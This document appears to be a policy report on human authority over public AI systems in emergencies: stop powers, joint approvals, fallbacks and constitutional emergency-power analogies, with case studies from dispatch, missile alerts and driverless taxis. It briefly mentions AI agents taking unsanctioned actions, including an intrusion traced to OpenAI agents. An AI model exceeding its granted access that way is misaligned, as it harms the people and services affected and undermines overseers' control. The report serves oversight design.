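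Members who hold shares of one key can renew them without changing the key. In the example above, they add a second random line that passes through zero, such as 4*x*. The new line is 7 + 7*x*, which gives shares of 3, 10 and 6 and the same secret, 7. A thief who combined member 1's old share of 10 with member 2's new one would get 10 instead of 7. Two old shares would still reveal the secret, so members have to destroy their old shares after renewing. ICANN guards against losing its devices by spreading a backup of the root key among seven keyholders, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

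Many organisations also keep an emergency credential that works without the usual approvals. A control body will probably need one, because a storm can cut off three members at once, but its use can become routine. A manager who used it properly in a flood may use it again for a late software fix because that is easier than finding three people. If nothing goes wrong, nobody complains, and after a year or two of such use the board's approval becomes a formality.

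The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which several national cyber-security agencies wrote together, recommends never giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access. British guidance from May 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, tells organisations to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access and who can stop it, and to withdraw elevated access after use.

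A control body could hold its own staff to the same standard. Its emergency credential might let them stop or restrict a system but never restart it, alert every member when used, and expire within hours, so that the board has to issue a new one. If the records contain more uses of the emergency credential than ordinary approvals, emergency access has become the normal procedure.

### What lies beyond the gate

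Stopping an AI system does not recall the instructions it has already sent. The Gulf News piece describes an agent that has passed a payment to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff would have to find out whether it had gone through. They might see no activity on a dashboard and think the problem was over while connected services were still carrying out earlier instructions. The operator therefore needs a list of outstanding instructions and the systems that received them, and it helps if unexecuted instructions expire quickly.

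The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice followed several incidents of AI models taking unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately by stopping their processes and, if necessary, cutting their network access and their links to the infrastructure that runs the models. It also favours short-lived credentials. If an agent's credentials expire every few minutes, it will lose access soon after the operator stops renewing them, even if nobody has found every running copy.

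Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports another recommendation, that outsiders should be able to tell easily whose agent they are dealing with. This might have shortened the four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. The article also quotes Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx, who says that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". Checkmarx may have a commercial interest because it sells security products, but the case for letting one person order a stop supports his view.

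The board has little control over a supplier's model. It can cut its own connection, which is usually enough for a local service, but it cannot halt the model for other customers, and even the supplier cannot switch off copies that other people run independently. A bigger problem is that the supplier can withdraw or alter the model without asking the board, as Anthropic's customers learned when it withdrew two models in June 2026. If version 4.2 of the routing software sends queries to a model on the supplier's computers, the gate can check the software's hash but cannot detect that the model changed overnight.

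A city could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, where the gate can check the model file before each start. The city would have to pay for the hardware and the staff to maintain it, and would still depend on suppliers, as ICANN found with the key it made in 2023. It could more cheaply require a fixed model version in the contract and test it every morning with the same few hundred past emergency calls. Some models answer the same question slightly differently each time, so the board would have to decide beforehand how large a difference to accept. Anything larger would count as an unapproved update, and the operator could switch to the safe fallback while the supplier explained it.

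## Emergency powers: who acts first and for how long

In the earlier calculation, a third approval took nearly eight minutes on average, even though every member eventually answered. Somebody has to be able to act alone during that time. The usual design lets a named duty officer restrict or stop the system, but only for listed reasons and only by moving it to its safe fallback. The officer can't order a restart, and the power to act alone expires after a few hours. A wider group must then confirm or reverse the stop.

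Some constitutions have long let one official act alone in an emergency for a limited time. Under the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996), the president can declare a state of national defence alone, but the declaration lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days. If Parliament isn't sitting, the president must summon it. A body that controls an AI system could adopt a similar rule, requiring an officer who stops the system to convene the board at once, so that the officer can't take advantage of the board not knowing.

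*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a Yale law professor's proposal for governing after terrorist attacks, describes how the Roman Republic limited emergency power. A consul could appoint a dictator but could not choose himself, and the dictator had to leave office after six months, with no renewal. About ninety dictators served over three hundred years, and none broke this rule. An equivalent rule for a duty officer would ban ordering a second stop of the AI system on the same facts once the first has expired.

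### The Right-to-Override

Nobody appears to have run a public AI system under a full set of rules like these. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) comes closest to a blueprint. It covers automated heating and ventilation, electricity distribution and traffic signals, but Mushkani has tested the idea only in simulations.

Mushkani divides the authority to pause an algorithm into three levels. In an *operator stop*, duty engineers may pause it for up to four hours when there is an immediate risk to safety or to the system itself. They must log the pause but need not wait for complete evidence. In a *municipal pause*, a designated city official may stop it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service have crossed agreed limits. In a *civic board hold*, a standing board with community representatives may stop it for up to 30 days when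 harm is material, persistent or systemic. The hold requires public notice and a plan to fix the problem. Any resident can request an override, but only the official or the board can grant the two longer kinds.

The municipal pause still leaves one person in charge for three days. A city that wanted joint authorisation would need to add a second approval for that period.

Four monitors decide when to intervene. One is a predicted hazard rate, with a limit of one in 10,000 per hour, or roughly one dangerous event in fourteen months of continuous running. Another counts the minutes in a day for which a group loses access to something it needs, with a limit of thirty. A third tracks service quality against a locally chosen standard. The fourth is the *disparity ratio*, which compares how hard the system hits a designated group with how hard it hits everyone else:

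*D* = (harm to the group ÷ the group's baseline) / (harm to others ÷ the others' baseline)

For power cuts, the harm is unserved energy, the electricity customers wanted but didn't get, and the baseline is their demand. If clinics and disabled residents lose 6 of the 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) they wanted while other customers lose 20 of 400, their loss rates are 6 and 5 per cent. *D*, the ratio of the two, is then 1.2, which is Mushkani's default threshold for an override. He offers all these limits as illustrations and wants each city to set its own. A city can't rely on the ratio alone because it doesn't measure the overall size of the loss, and would stay at 1 if everybody lost half their electricity.

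At every step, a gating algorithm computes the system's next action and checks the monitors. If all the monitors are within bounds, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm looks up which of the three levels applies, logs the evidence, notifies people, switches to that level's fallback, and starts a timer and a review, all without a vote. Yet the policy articles in the same proposal require a decision by the city official, or a board resolution, for the two longer levels. The simplest way to reconcile the algorithm with the articles is to let it trigger only the first four hours and let people decide on anything longer.

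Mushkani also argues, in a lemma about fairness, that if *D* stays at or below 1.2 at every step while a fallback is running, then *D* for the whole period is also at most 1.2. The proof fails because it adds up the step-by-step rates and treats the result as a ratio of totals. Suppose protected customers want 9 MWh in the evening and 1 MWh overnight, while everyone else wants 1 and then 9. The grid cuts both groups by half in the evening and by a tenth overnight, so *D* is 1 each time. But the protected customers lose 4.6 of their 10 MWh (4.5 + 0.1) and the others lose 1.4 of theirs (0.5 + 0.9), so *D* for the whole period is 3.3.

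The lemma holds when both groups' demand rises and falls together. Where it doesn't, as with older people who are at home when cuts are deepest, a city should limit the running total as well as each step.

### What the simulations tested

The power simulation covers one day of shortage in fifteen-minute steps. The ordinary controller optimises an objective that disadvantages protected customers, while the fallback shares out cuts under a fairness cap and reserves some lines. In the traffic simulation, a grid of sixteen junctions switches from signals that favour traffic flow to fixed timings, with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses.

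| Simulated result | Ordinary controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Unserved energy, protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Unserved energy, everyone else | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Unserved energy, total | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Mean deviation in the gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

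The override moved the cuts from protected customers to everyone else, whose losses more than doubled, and saved no electricity. A ratio of 0.69 means that protected customers lost about 31 per cent less than the others in proportion to their demand, so the fallback went well beyond equal treatment. Favouring them may be right if some depend on medical equipment, but it is a political choice. In a third simulation, a community centre was kept warm for older people until ten at night, which ended two hours of discomfort and used 1.1 per cent more energy.

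All the data are synthetic. City staff and community groups helped choose the monitors and rehearsed escalation in tabletop exercises, but they supplied no operating records and endorsed none of the thresholds. No human board made decisions in any of the runs. The gains come from the fallback policy, so a city that permanently adopted the pedestrian-friendly timings might get the same shorter waits without a board. The simulations are decent evidence that a well-chosen fallback can be fairer than a badly chosen objective, but they don't test whether an engineer would stop the system in time or whether a board would support the engineer afterwards.

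### When nobody answers

Mushkani sets no rule for restarting the algorithm, or for cases where an engineer is asleep, a phone line is dead or a board fails to vote. The time limits make these gaps more serious, because a pause that can last only four hours presumably ends with the algorithm resuming control, whether or not it has been repaired.

Succession is the easiest gap to fill. If South Africa's president can't serve, the deputy president takes over, then a minister designated by the president, then one designated by the cabinet, and then the speaker of parliament. Under the constitution, as published by the Constitutional Court of South Africa, whoever steps in has all the president's powers after taking an oath. A control body can copy the fixed order and the full powers, but it also needs a time limit, because a duty officer may have only missed a call. For example, an officer who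 hasn't acknowledged an alarm within five minutes could lose authority to the next person on the list, who keeps it until both log a handover. Without this handover, the first officer may wake up and countermand an order without knowing why the second gave it.

Deputies help a great deal with ordinary absences. On the earlier figures, the chair of a five-member board fails to reach three members about once in 117 attempts. If each member has a deputy who is as easy to reach, that falls to about once in 100,000. But when the 2 per cent chance of a storm that cuts off everybody is included, the failure rate is about 2 per cent with deputies and 2.8 per cent without. Some deputies should therefore live in another town and be reachable without the local phone network.

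The safest rule for an officer who can't reach anyone is that losing contact never adds to his or her powers. The officer still can't restart the system or extend it to new districts. People can also lose contact with the system itself. Engineers could prepare for this by giving the system short-lived credentials and making it switch to its fallback whenever nobody renews them. Every network failure would then stop the system, so this method suits only services whose fallback works without the network.

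It is harder to decide what should happen when a vote is missed. If the stop lapses, a dangerous system may come back on, but if it continues, a single officer's decision stays in force indefinitely. Ackerman points to a third option in German law, where a small joint committee acts for the two houses of parliament when they can't convene.

A control body could name a similar panel of three people from outside the area, any two of whom can decide. The system would stay on its fallback while the decision passed from the board to the panel. If the panel didn't decide either, the stop would lapse shortly before the fallback was expected to fail, based on how long it had lasted in drills. Even then, the operator would restore only the parts of the service where the fault hadn't appeared. This default assumes, like the earlier arithmetic, that a wrongful stop does much less harm than a wrongful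 restart. Where the fallback is nearly as dangerous as the fault, the panel should have minutes or hours to decide rather than days.

### Rising majorities

Emergency powers often remain in force after the emergency ends. Israel's parliament can renew its state of emergency every year, and renewal has become routine, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. The article describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions specify who can declare an emergency and how, but not how it should end.

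Ackerman proposes making each renewal harder than the last. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks if it wasn't. The emergency would then expire unless a simple majority approved it for two or three months. Continuing for another two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the two months after that 70 per cent, and any later period 80 per cent. After an emergency ended, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall on the same timetable.

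He argues that repeated votes stop people from getting used to emergency rule, and that rising thresholds give a growing share of the opposition a veto. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators who supported the emergency in the first vote can oppose it in a later one without looking weak. He prefers this to a fixed end date like Poland's, where an emergency may last ninety days with one extension of sixty, whatever is happening in the country. Mushkani's thirty-day hold, which has no rule for renewal, has the same weakness.

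South Africa has a simpler version in force. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members and each later one needs 60 per cent, according to Acts Online's text of the constitution.

Officials may avoid such a rule by using a different power. During the Covid pandemic, South Africa's government relied on a "state of disaster", a separate legal category that a single minister could extend. BusinessTech's *South Africa’s state of disaster extended as it passes the two-year mark* (2022) reports that the minister had added another month, which would take the total to 25 months. David Cole made a similar objection to Ackerman in The New York Review of Books, pointing out that existing emergency powers had not stopped the American government from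 also claiming war powers after the attacks of September 2001.

Cole also argued that an ordinary statute requiring rising majorities wouldn't bind Congress, because a bare majority could repeal it with the president's approval. Legislators would probably repeal it if the pressure after a second attack was as great as Ackerman predicted. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, likewise argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. Cole's third objection was that American courts, though far from perfect, had protected vulnerable people's rights more reliably than Congress.

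In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubted that a power lasting hundreds of days was short. They expected politicians to find it hard not to declare an emergency once the label was available, and they warned that repeated votes and supermajority rules could push groups towards extremes. According to Tribe and Gudridge, Ackerman replied in *This Is Not a War* that they were extrapolating from research better suited to juries. That may be a fair defence of a legislature, but the research may still apply to a five-member control body, which is much more like a jury.

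No control body appears to have used rising majorities for an AI system, and applying them directly to a stop would be a mistake. On a board of five, Ackerman's four thresholds are three, three, four and four votes. On the earlier figures, a justified stop would get at least three votes 86 per cent of the time, but at least four only 57 per cent of the time. It would survive all four votes 24 per cent of the time if members judged afresh each time, and at best 57 per cent if they always repeated their earlier votes. A dangerous system would therefore restart at least 43 per cent of the time because two or more of the five members were absent or wrong.

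Ackerman wants an exceptional state to become harder to continue over time. I think running an AI system with a known fault is an exceptional state. A board may have to allow it for a while, for instance because the staff covering for the software are exhausted. It could require three votes to keep the system running for the first week, four for the second and all five after that. A stop that lasts more than thirty days is no longer an emergency, and the board should follow its ordinary process to decide whether to repair, replace or retire the system.

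The objections still apply on this smaller scale. A board majority about to lose a vote could amend the rule, so the rule should be in the city's ordinance, which the board can't change. Ackerman would likewise bar changes to the basic laws on government during an emergency. If the board reversed an operator's stop, the operator might take the software offline and call it maintenance, so any unplanned outage longer than an hour should count as a stop.

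Ackerman also expected officials to hide embarrassing facts as they came to need more votes, so he proposed giving the opposition a majority on the oversight committees and holding a public inquest after the emergency. A board of five could apply the same idea by letting any single member demand the logs and having someone who voted against the majority lead the review afterwards.

### From first alarm to restart

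Before voting to restart, the board should require an explanation of the fault and a repair that handles the cases that caused the stop. It should also ask for a trial in *shadow mode*, in which the software runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Mushkani proposes shadow mode before a system first goes live, and it would suit a restart equally well. The software can then return gradually, starting with a district or two, while staff stay ready to take over again.

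The timetable below applies these rules to the invented ambulance board from earlier. As its fallback, dispatchers choose ambulances and routes from a map, and they have kept this up for three days in drills. The times are starting points that a city would need to test.

| Time | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:10 | An alarm reports that the software has sent two ambulances towards a flooded bridge. | The duty officer has five minutes to acknowledge it. |
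| 02:15 | The first officer hasn't answered, and the second takes over. | Authority passes down a fixed list. |
| 02:19 | The second officer stops the software across the city. | One person can order a stop, for up to four hours. |
| 02:20 | The officer calls every member and deputy. | Whoever stops the system must summon the board. |
| 06:19 | Two members have voted to confirm the stop. The storm has cut off the others. | The fallback continues and the outside panel takes over. |
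| 08:40 | Two panel members in another city confirm the stop. | The panel's decision lasts until the board can meet, or 72 hours at most. |
| Sunday 15:00 | The supplier finds that the software had stopped receiving road closures, and repairs it. | The operator can't restart it, even with the repair in hand. |
| Monday 10:00 | Four members meet and vote to keep the software off during tests. | Three votes confirm the stop. |
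| Monday 12:00 | The repaired version begins a day in shadow mode. | The independent tester compares its choices with the dispatchers'. |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The board votes three to one to restart in two districts. | Three members sign an order naming the version and the districts. |
| Thursday 14:00 | After two days without a fault, the board extends the restart to the whole city. | This is a new order and needs three new signatures. |
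| Within 30 days | The member who voted against the restart publishes a review. | A dissenter leads it. |

The software was out of use for about three and a half days, half a day longer than the dispatchers had worked without it in any drill. If they had begun to make mistakes on Monday night, the board could have let the repaired version run before its tests were finished, but only in districts far from the river. Because the repair was unproven, this would have required three votes and lasted one week, and extending it would have required a fourth vote.

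## Emergency services: dispatch and public warnings

The invented ambulance board had only one piece of software to control, but a real emergency call centre may run several, and stopping some matters much more than stopping others.

Transcription and translation are now common. Fort Worth, Texas, began a pilot in February 2025 that does both almost instantly during a call. According to a meeting summary on Citizen Portal, 1.7 million calls were transcribed and more than 10,000 translated, but the summary looks automated and needs checking. In December 2025 the emergency communications district for north central Texas approved up to $300,000 for a similar pilot, partly to prepare for World Cup crowds, according to GovTech.

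Other software assesses staff performance. In Long Beach, California, it scores every call for the dispatcher's tone, follow-up questions and judgement, and the scores count towards each employee's evaluation. The City of Long Beach's *LB9-1-1 Leverages AI for Quality Assurance* reports the supplier's claim that about 250 other centres use the product.

Voice agents mostly answer non-emergency lines. Charleston County, South Carolina, uses one called Matthew for administrative calls, according to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025). The Fort Worth summary describes another, Ava, which handled about 26 per cent of 12,000 non-emergency calls in live trials. New Orleans, unusually, uses an agent on its emergency line, but only for repeat reports of a crash.

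The riskiest uses are sorting emergency calls and choosing which ambulance to send. Seattle's software helps sort calls by prompting dispatchers to consider the nurse line, and similar software checks calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Most published figures are counts of calls processed, which are weak evidence of whether patients got help sooner or were more likely to survive.

### What is lost when staff switch it off

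The best controlled evidence is several years old. From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency service ran a model that analysed calls and estimated, second by second, the probability of a cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the model. The dispatcher's screen showed the model's alert for about half of the calls it flagged, chosen at random.

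Among 654 flagged calls in which a national registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, with or without the alert.

Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. But fewer than one in five of its alerts were correct, which may be why dispatchers didn't always act on them.

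The trial could have missed a modest benefit because its sample size was chosen to detect a ten-point improvement. An improvement that large was impossible, since dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a range for the alerts' effect from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

The trial also shows a control body what happens when the alerts are switched off, because some dispatchers had their alerts hidden and worked without them. The loss was probably small. The model was also unavailable for about a quarter of all calls during the study, and the centre answered those calls in the usual way. Dispatchers had a practised fallback because they had never stopped recognising cardiac arrests themselves.

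Michael Sayre, the medical director of Seattle's fire department, was one of the trial's authors. The rise in calls to the nurse line suggests that the Seattle prompts may have changed dispatchers' behaviour more than the Copenhagen alerts did.

If staff switched off translation, call-takers would go back to typing their own notes and bringing an interpreter onto the line. In Fort Worth, the software translated about one call in 170, so the average call would hardly change, but a caller who needed an interpreter might lose minutes. If staff switched off a voice agent that handled 26 per cent of calls, the people answering that line would have about 35 per cent more calls to take.

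Public accounts of these systems usually explain who can overrule a single output, but seldom who can turn the whole system off during a shift. The shift supervisor is the obvious choice because they are in the room and can see the queue. The supervisor needs a separate switch for each function, because one who has to turn off translation to stop faulty prompts may leave the prompts on.

Call-takers also need to be free to ignore the software. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates told Beekman that incentives to agree with the AI could erode human judgement. If a centre's automated scoring counted agreement with prompts as good performance, dispatchers would have a reason to stop overruling them. The control body should therefore approve the scoring criteria as well as the prompts.

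### How EU law classifies emergency-call software

The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate or classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, or set their priorities. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a person confirm the output does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. The American federal test is less strict, because officials could argue that a dispatcher's review takes the software out of the high-impact category.

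One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a call-taker talks to the caller. It counts as high-risk because it helps to classify the call. Software that listens to callers waiting in a queue and alerts staff to the most urgent calls also counts as high-risk, even though staff decide what to do. Seattle's prompts would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe.

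Software that only transcribes a call is outside the high-risk category, even if it picks out keywords. The Commission reasons that such software helps a person evaluate the call but does not evaluate it. That is a reasonable legal distinction, but a transcript that turns "can't breathe" into "can breathe" could mislead a call-taker as badly as a wrong classification. A city's control body should probably oversee transcription software even if the law does not treat it as high-risk.

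The draft treats fires and floods similarly. It classes software that recommends where to send firefighters as high-risk, but not software that only models how a fire might spread. Its list of covered uses doesn't mention warnings to the public, so this part of the Act might not cover an AI system that recommended a mass warning without dispatching anyone. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026 and may still change it.

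### London without its paper backup

The London Ambulance Service computer system that failed in 1992 was conventional software, but it chose an ambulance for each call, a task that cities now consider giving to AI. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) says that staff had used the system semi-manually for months before the failure, taking calls on the computer, printing the details on paper, and overriding its choice of vehicle when necessary.

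At seven in the morning on Monday 26 October, managers switched to full automation. They removed the paper backup, rearranged the control room, merged three areas of London into one, and told staff to use only the vehicles the computer proposed. The system had 81 known faults, two of them severe by the service's own definition.

The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. As the morning got busier, it lost track of them. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or passed over the nearest ambulance. Each discrepancy added a message for staff to deal with, and the growing list slowed the system further. People still waiting rang again, and the average time a call rang before staff answered peaked at about ten minutes. At one stage someone cleared the list to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

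The computer had not failed in a technical sense. The inquiry concluded that it had largely done what its designers intended, and that the service carried fewer patients than on an average October day. An alarm that checked only whether the system was running would not have detected a problem. A control body needs to base its stop conditions on what happens to callers, such as how long they wait for an answer or how often two ambulances arrive at one address.

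On the afternoon of 27 October, the control room returned to the semi-manual method and added call-takers. This worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the system froze. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and the memory had run out. Restarting the workstations didn't help. The standby computer didn't take over, because the supplier had set it up for the paperless version and nobody had tested it with the printers.

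Control-room staff and managers listened to the voice tapes to make sure they had lost no calls, took advice from senior management, and switched to paper, radio and telephone. It was a quiet hour, so little harm followed. Staff already knew how to use the two fallbacks that worked, but the third, which failed, had existed mainly in the specification.

The service's board had provided little protection, because it accepted repeated assurances from its executives that they were fixing the problems and never commissioned a full independent review. The ambulance charter sets aside a separate budget for an independent tester to prevent this, but that will only help if members ask for the results before they vote.

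The number of deaths is uncertain. *Safety failure*, an account of the collapse, repeats a belief that it caused about 20. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. The delays may still have caused deaths, since a coroner may be unable to tell whether a faster ambulance would have saved a patient, but the lack of such a finding is a good reason not to present the figure as fact.

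The London Ambulance Service's dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017. By then the service had several layers of contingency plans, often involving help from other ambulance services, according to its *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). A city that shares a supplier with its neighbours should check that one faulty update couldn't disable all their dispatch systems.

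### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On 13 January 2018, one employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. No AI was involved. The timeline below draws on the agency's *HI-EMA statement on missile launch false alarm* (2018), reports by MPR News (2018) and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, and the findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks.

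| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | During a shift change, the night supervisor began an unannounced drill by phoning the day shift. The message included "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "This is not a drill". |
| 8:07 | The officer at the alert terminal believed the attack was real and sent a live warning. |
| 8:09 | The governor learned that the warning was false. |
| 8:10 | The head of the state's military forces confirmed with U.S. Pacific Command that there was no missile. |
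| 8:13 | The agency cancelled the alert. This stopped it from reaching more phones, but told nothing to people who had already received it. |
| 8:20 | The agency announced the false alarm on social media. |
| About 8:25 | The governor's office posted its own correction, late because he didn't know his Twitter password. |
| 8:45 | A correction went out through the official alert system. |

Officials first said that Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 was sent because someone had pressed the wrong button. FCC investigators found that the software had asked the officer, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and that the officer had clicked yes. A prompt like this can catch an accidental click, but it won't stop someone who believes that a missile is coming.

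A second person would probably have stopped the alert, since other officers who heard the recording told investigators that they had recognised it as an exercise. But the recording was contradictory and could have misled two people as easily as one. The day supervisor wasn't there to clear up the confusion. The agency had also run six missile drills in the previous eight days, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). The FCC thought that running drills so often without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely.

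The agency then changed its rules to require two people to approve every test and live alert, according to Fowlkes's (2018) testimony to Congress, *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*. This addresses how the warning went out, but not why it took 38 minutes to correct. For 35 of those minutes, the state already had confirmation from the military that there was no missile.

The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert. The officer who had sent the alert was told to cancel it but "just sat there and didn't respond", according to the state investigation quoted in DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*. A colleague had to take over the computer. The agency later prepared a correction template. Damage to public trust may outlast the panic. In The Christian Science Monitor's *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness*, one resident said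 he would "have to think twice before acting on any future advisory".

The power to cancel a warning therefore needs as much planning as the power to send one. Every officer on duty should have it, because the sender may freeze, be absent, or still believe the warning. Agencies should write the correction beforehand and send it through the same channels as the alert. Stopping the rebroadcast at 8:13 didn't correct the alert for people who had already received it, just as stopping an AI system doesn't recall instructions it has already sent.

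A mistaken correction could be worse than a false alarm, since it might bring people out of shelter during a real attack. Officials should therefore confirm that an alert was false before correcting it, but they don't need to convene a board to do so. In Hawaii, officials called Pacific Command and had confirmation within three minutes of the alert. After such a confirmation, one officer should be able to send the correction alone.

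### Which decisions to share

People would die if individual calls needed joint authorisation. The London service received about 1.6 million calls a year at the time of its 2017 report, or one every 20 seconds. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who gave instructions for chest compressions began about two and a half minutes into the call. On the earlier figures, a five-member board would take four and a half minutes on average to give a second approval. The dispatcher taking the call therefore has to decide, and can ask a supervisor if there is time.

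The rules for sorting calls are a much better subject for a group, because a board can spend a month on them without delaying anyone's treatment. Copenhagen, for instance, could have required dispatchers to treat every alert as a cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that over the trial period this would have identified 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest identified. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free and who would wait longer as a result.

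Seattle's prompts carry the opposite risk, because a wrong prompt can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one. A board should ask for evidence of patient outcomes before it approves a rule that lowers the response to a call. Seattle had no such evidence. The board should also vote again whenever the software takes on a new task. Seattle's fire department first used the software's AI only to check completed calls, then moved it to live calls without public review. A vote to buy a product isn't enough if board members haven't seen how it will handle calls.

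Mass warnings need approval from two people, who should be on-duty staff rather than board members because a missile may leave only minutes to take shelter. For a slower danger such as a flood, a strategic coordinating group may have time to agree which districts to warn and what to tell residents.

If an AI system recommends the warning, the second officer should check evidence from outside the system, such as by reading a river gauge or calling the military. If only one officer is on duty, as may happen at night, a neighbouring warning centre could give the second approval by phone, provided its staff have practised doing so and have their own access to the evidence. The state must decide beforehand which warnings one person may send alone if the phone lines are also down. A tsunami warning might qualify if an official gauge has already recorded the wave, because people could drown during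 a delay, while a false alarm would mostly mean an unnecessary walk to higher ground.

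## Transport: driverless fleets in an emergency

Driverless taxis belong to private companies, so a fire crew that finds one in its way has to get the company to act, whereas an ambulance dispatcher overrules software used by his or her own service. In California the crew now has a legal right to a quick answer under AB 1777, a 2024 statute that took effect on 1 July 2026. On 28 April of that year, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to driverless-vehicle companies, adopted detailed rules for applying the statute. California's system is one of the few working examples of public officials holding emergency powers over an AI system that somebody else runs.

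### Two failures in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

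Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the department, the staff showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which officials learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection, and had relied on the video instead of telling officials what it showed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator.

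The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to the federal regulator, $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more than these payments did. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

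The dragging took seconds, so no official could have prevented it. This fits Perez's finding that in most incidents of physical harm, people lacked the technology to stop the system rather than the legal authority to do so. But a regulator could have taken the rest of the fleet off the road sooner if it had known what happened.

The new rules only partly close this gap. Companies must keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise failed to disclose what its car did after the collision. The DMV can also demand video of an incident, and can immediately suspend the permit of a company that misrepresents safety information.

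The second failure happened during a power cut in San Francisco. A substation fire on Saturday 20 December 2025 blacked out about a third of the city, and Waymo suspended its service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). The traffic signals had gone dark, and driverless cars stopped in junctions and blocked major streets. Particle News' *Waymo announces fleet updates after San Francisco blackout stalled robotaxis*, a news digest, relays the company's explanation that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, and that these requests overwhelmed the staff.

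A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose 500 cars are on the road and remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour, so about eight requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each moving car asks every five minutes, then stands still until it gets an answer. Stopped cars accumulate until requests arrive no faster than staff can answer them. At that point 200 moving cars send 40 requests a minute, and the other 300 are standing in the road, for 7.5 minutes each time (300 ÷ 40). Doubling the staff would reduce the number standing still to 100.

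City officials couldn't get through to Waymo that night until the mayor telephoned personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. A Waymo manager later accepted full responsibility for the "communication gaps". The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written site relaying TechCrunch, reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, that there were nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, and that people had to move over 60 cars by hand. These numbers need checking against TechCrunch's original report, but Waymo doesn't dispute that it was hard to reach.

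### When standing still is the hazard

A *minimal risk condition* is the state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a dark junction may meet that definition and still hold up a fire engine. Under the deployment rules, companies must also explain how a failing car will move clear of traffic "to the extent practicable", but the Cruise taxi was doing this when it dragged the woman.

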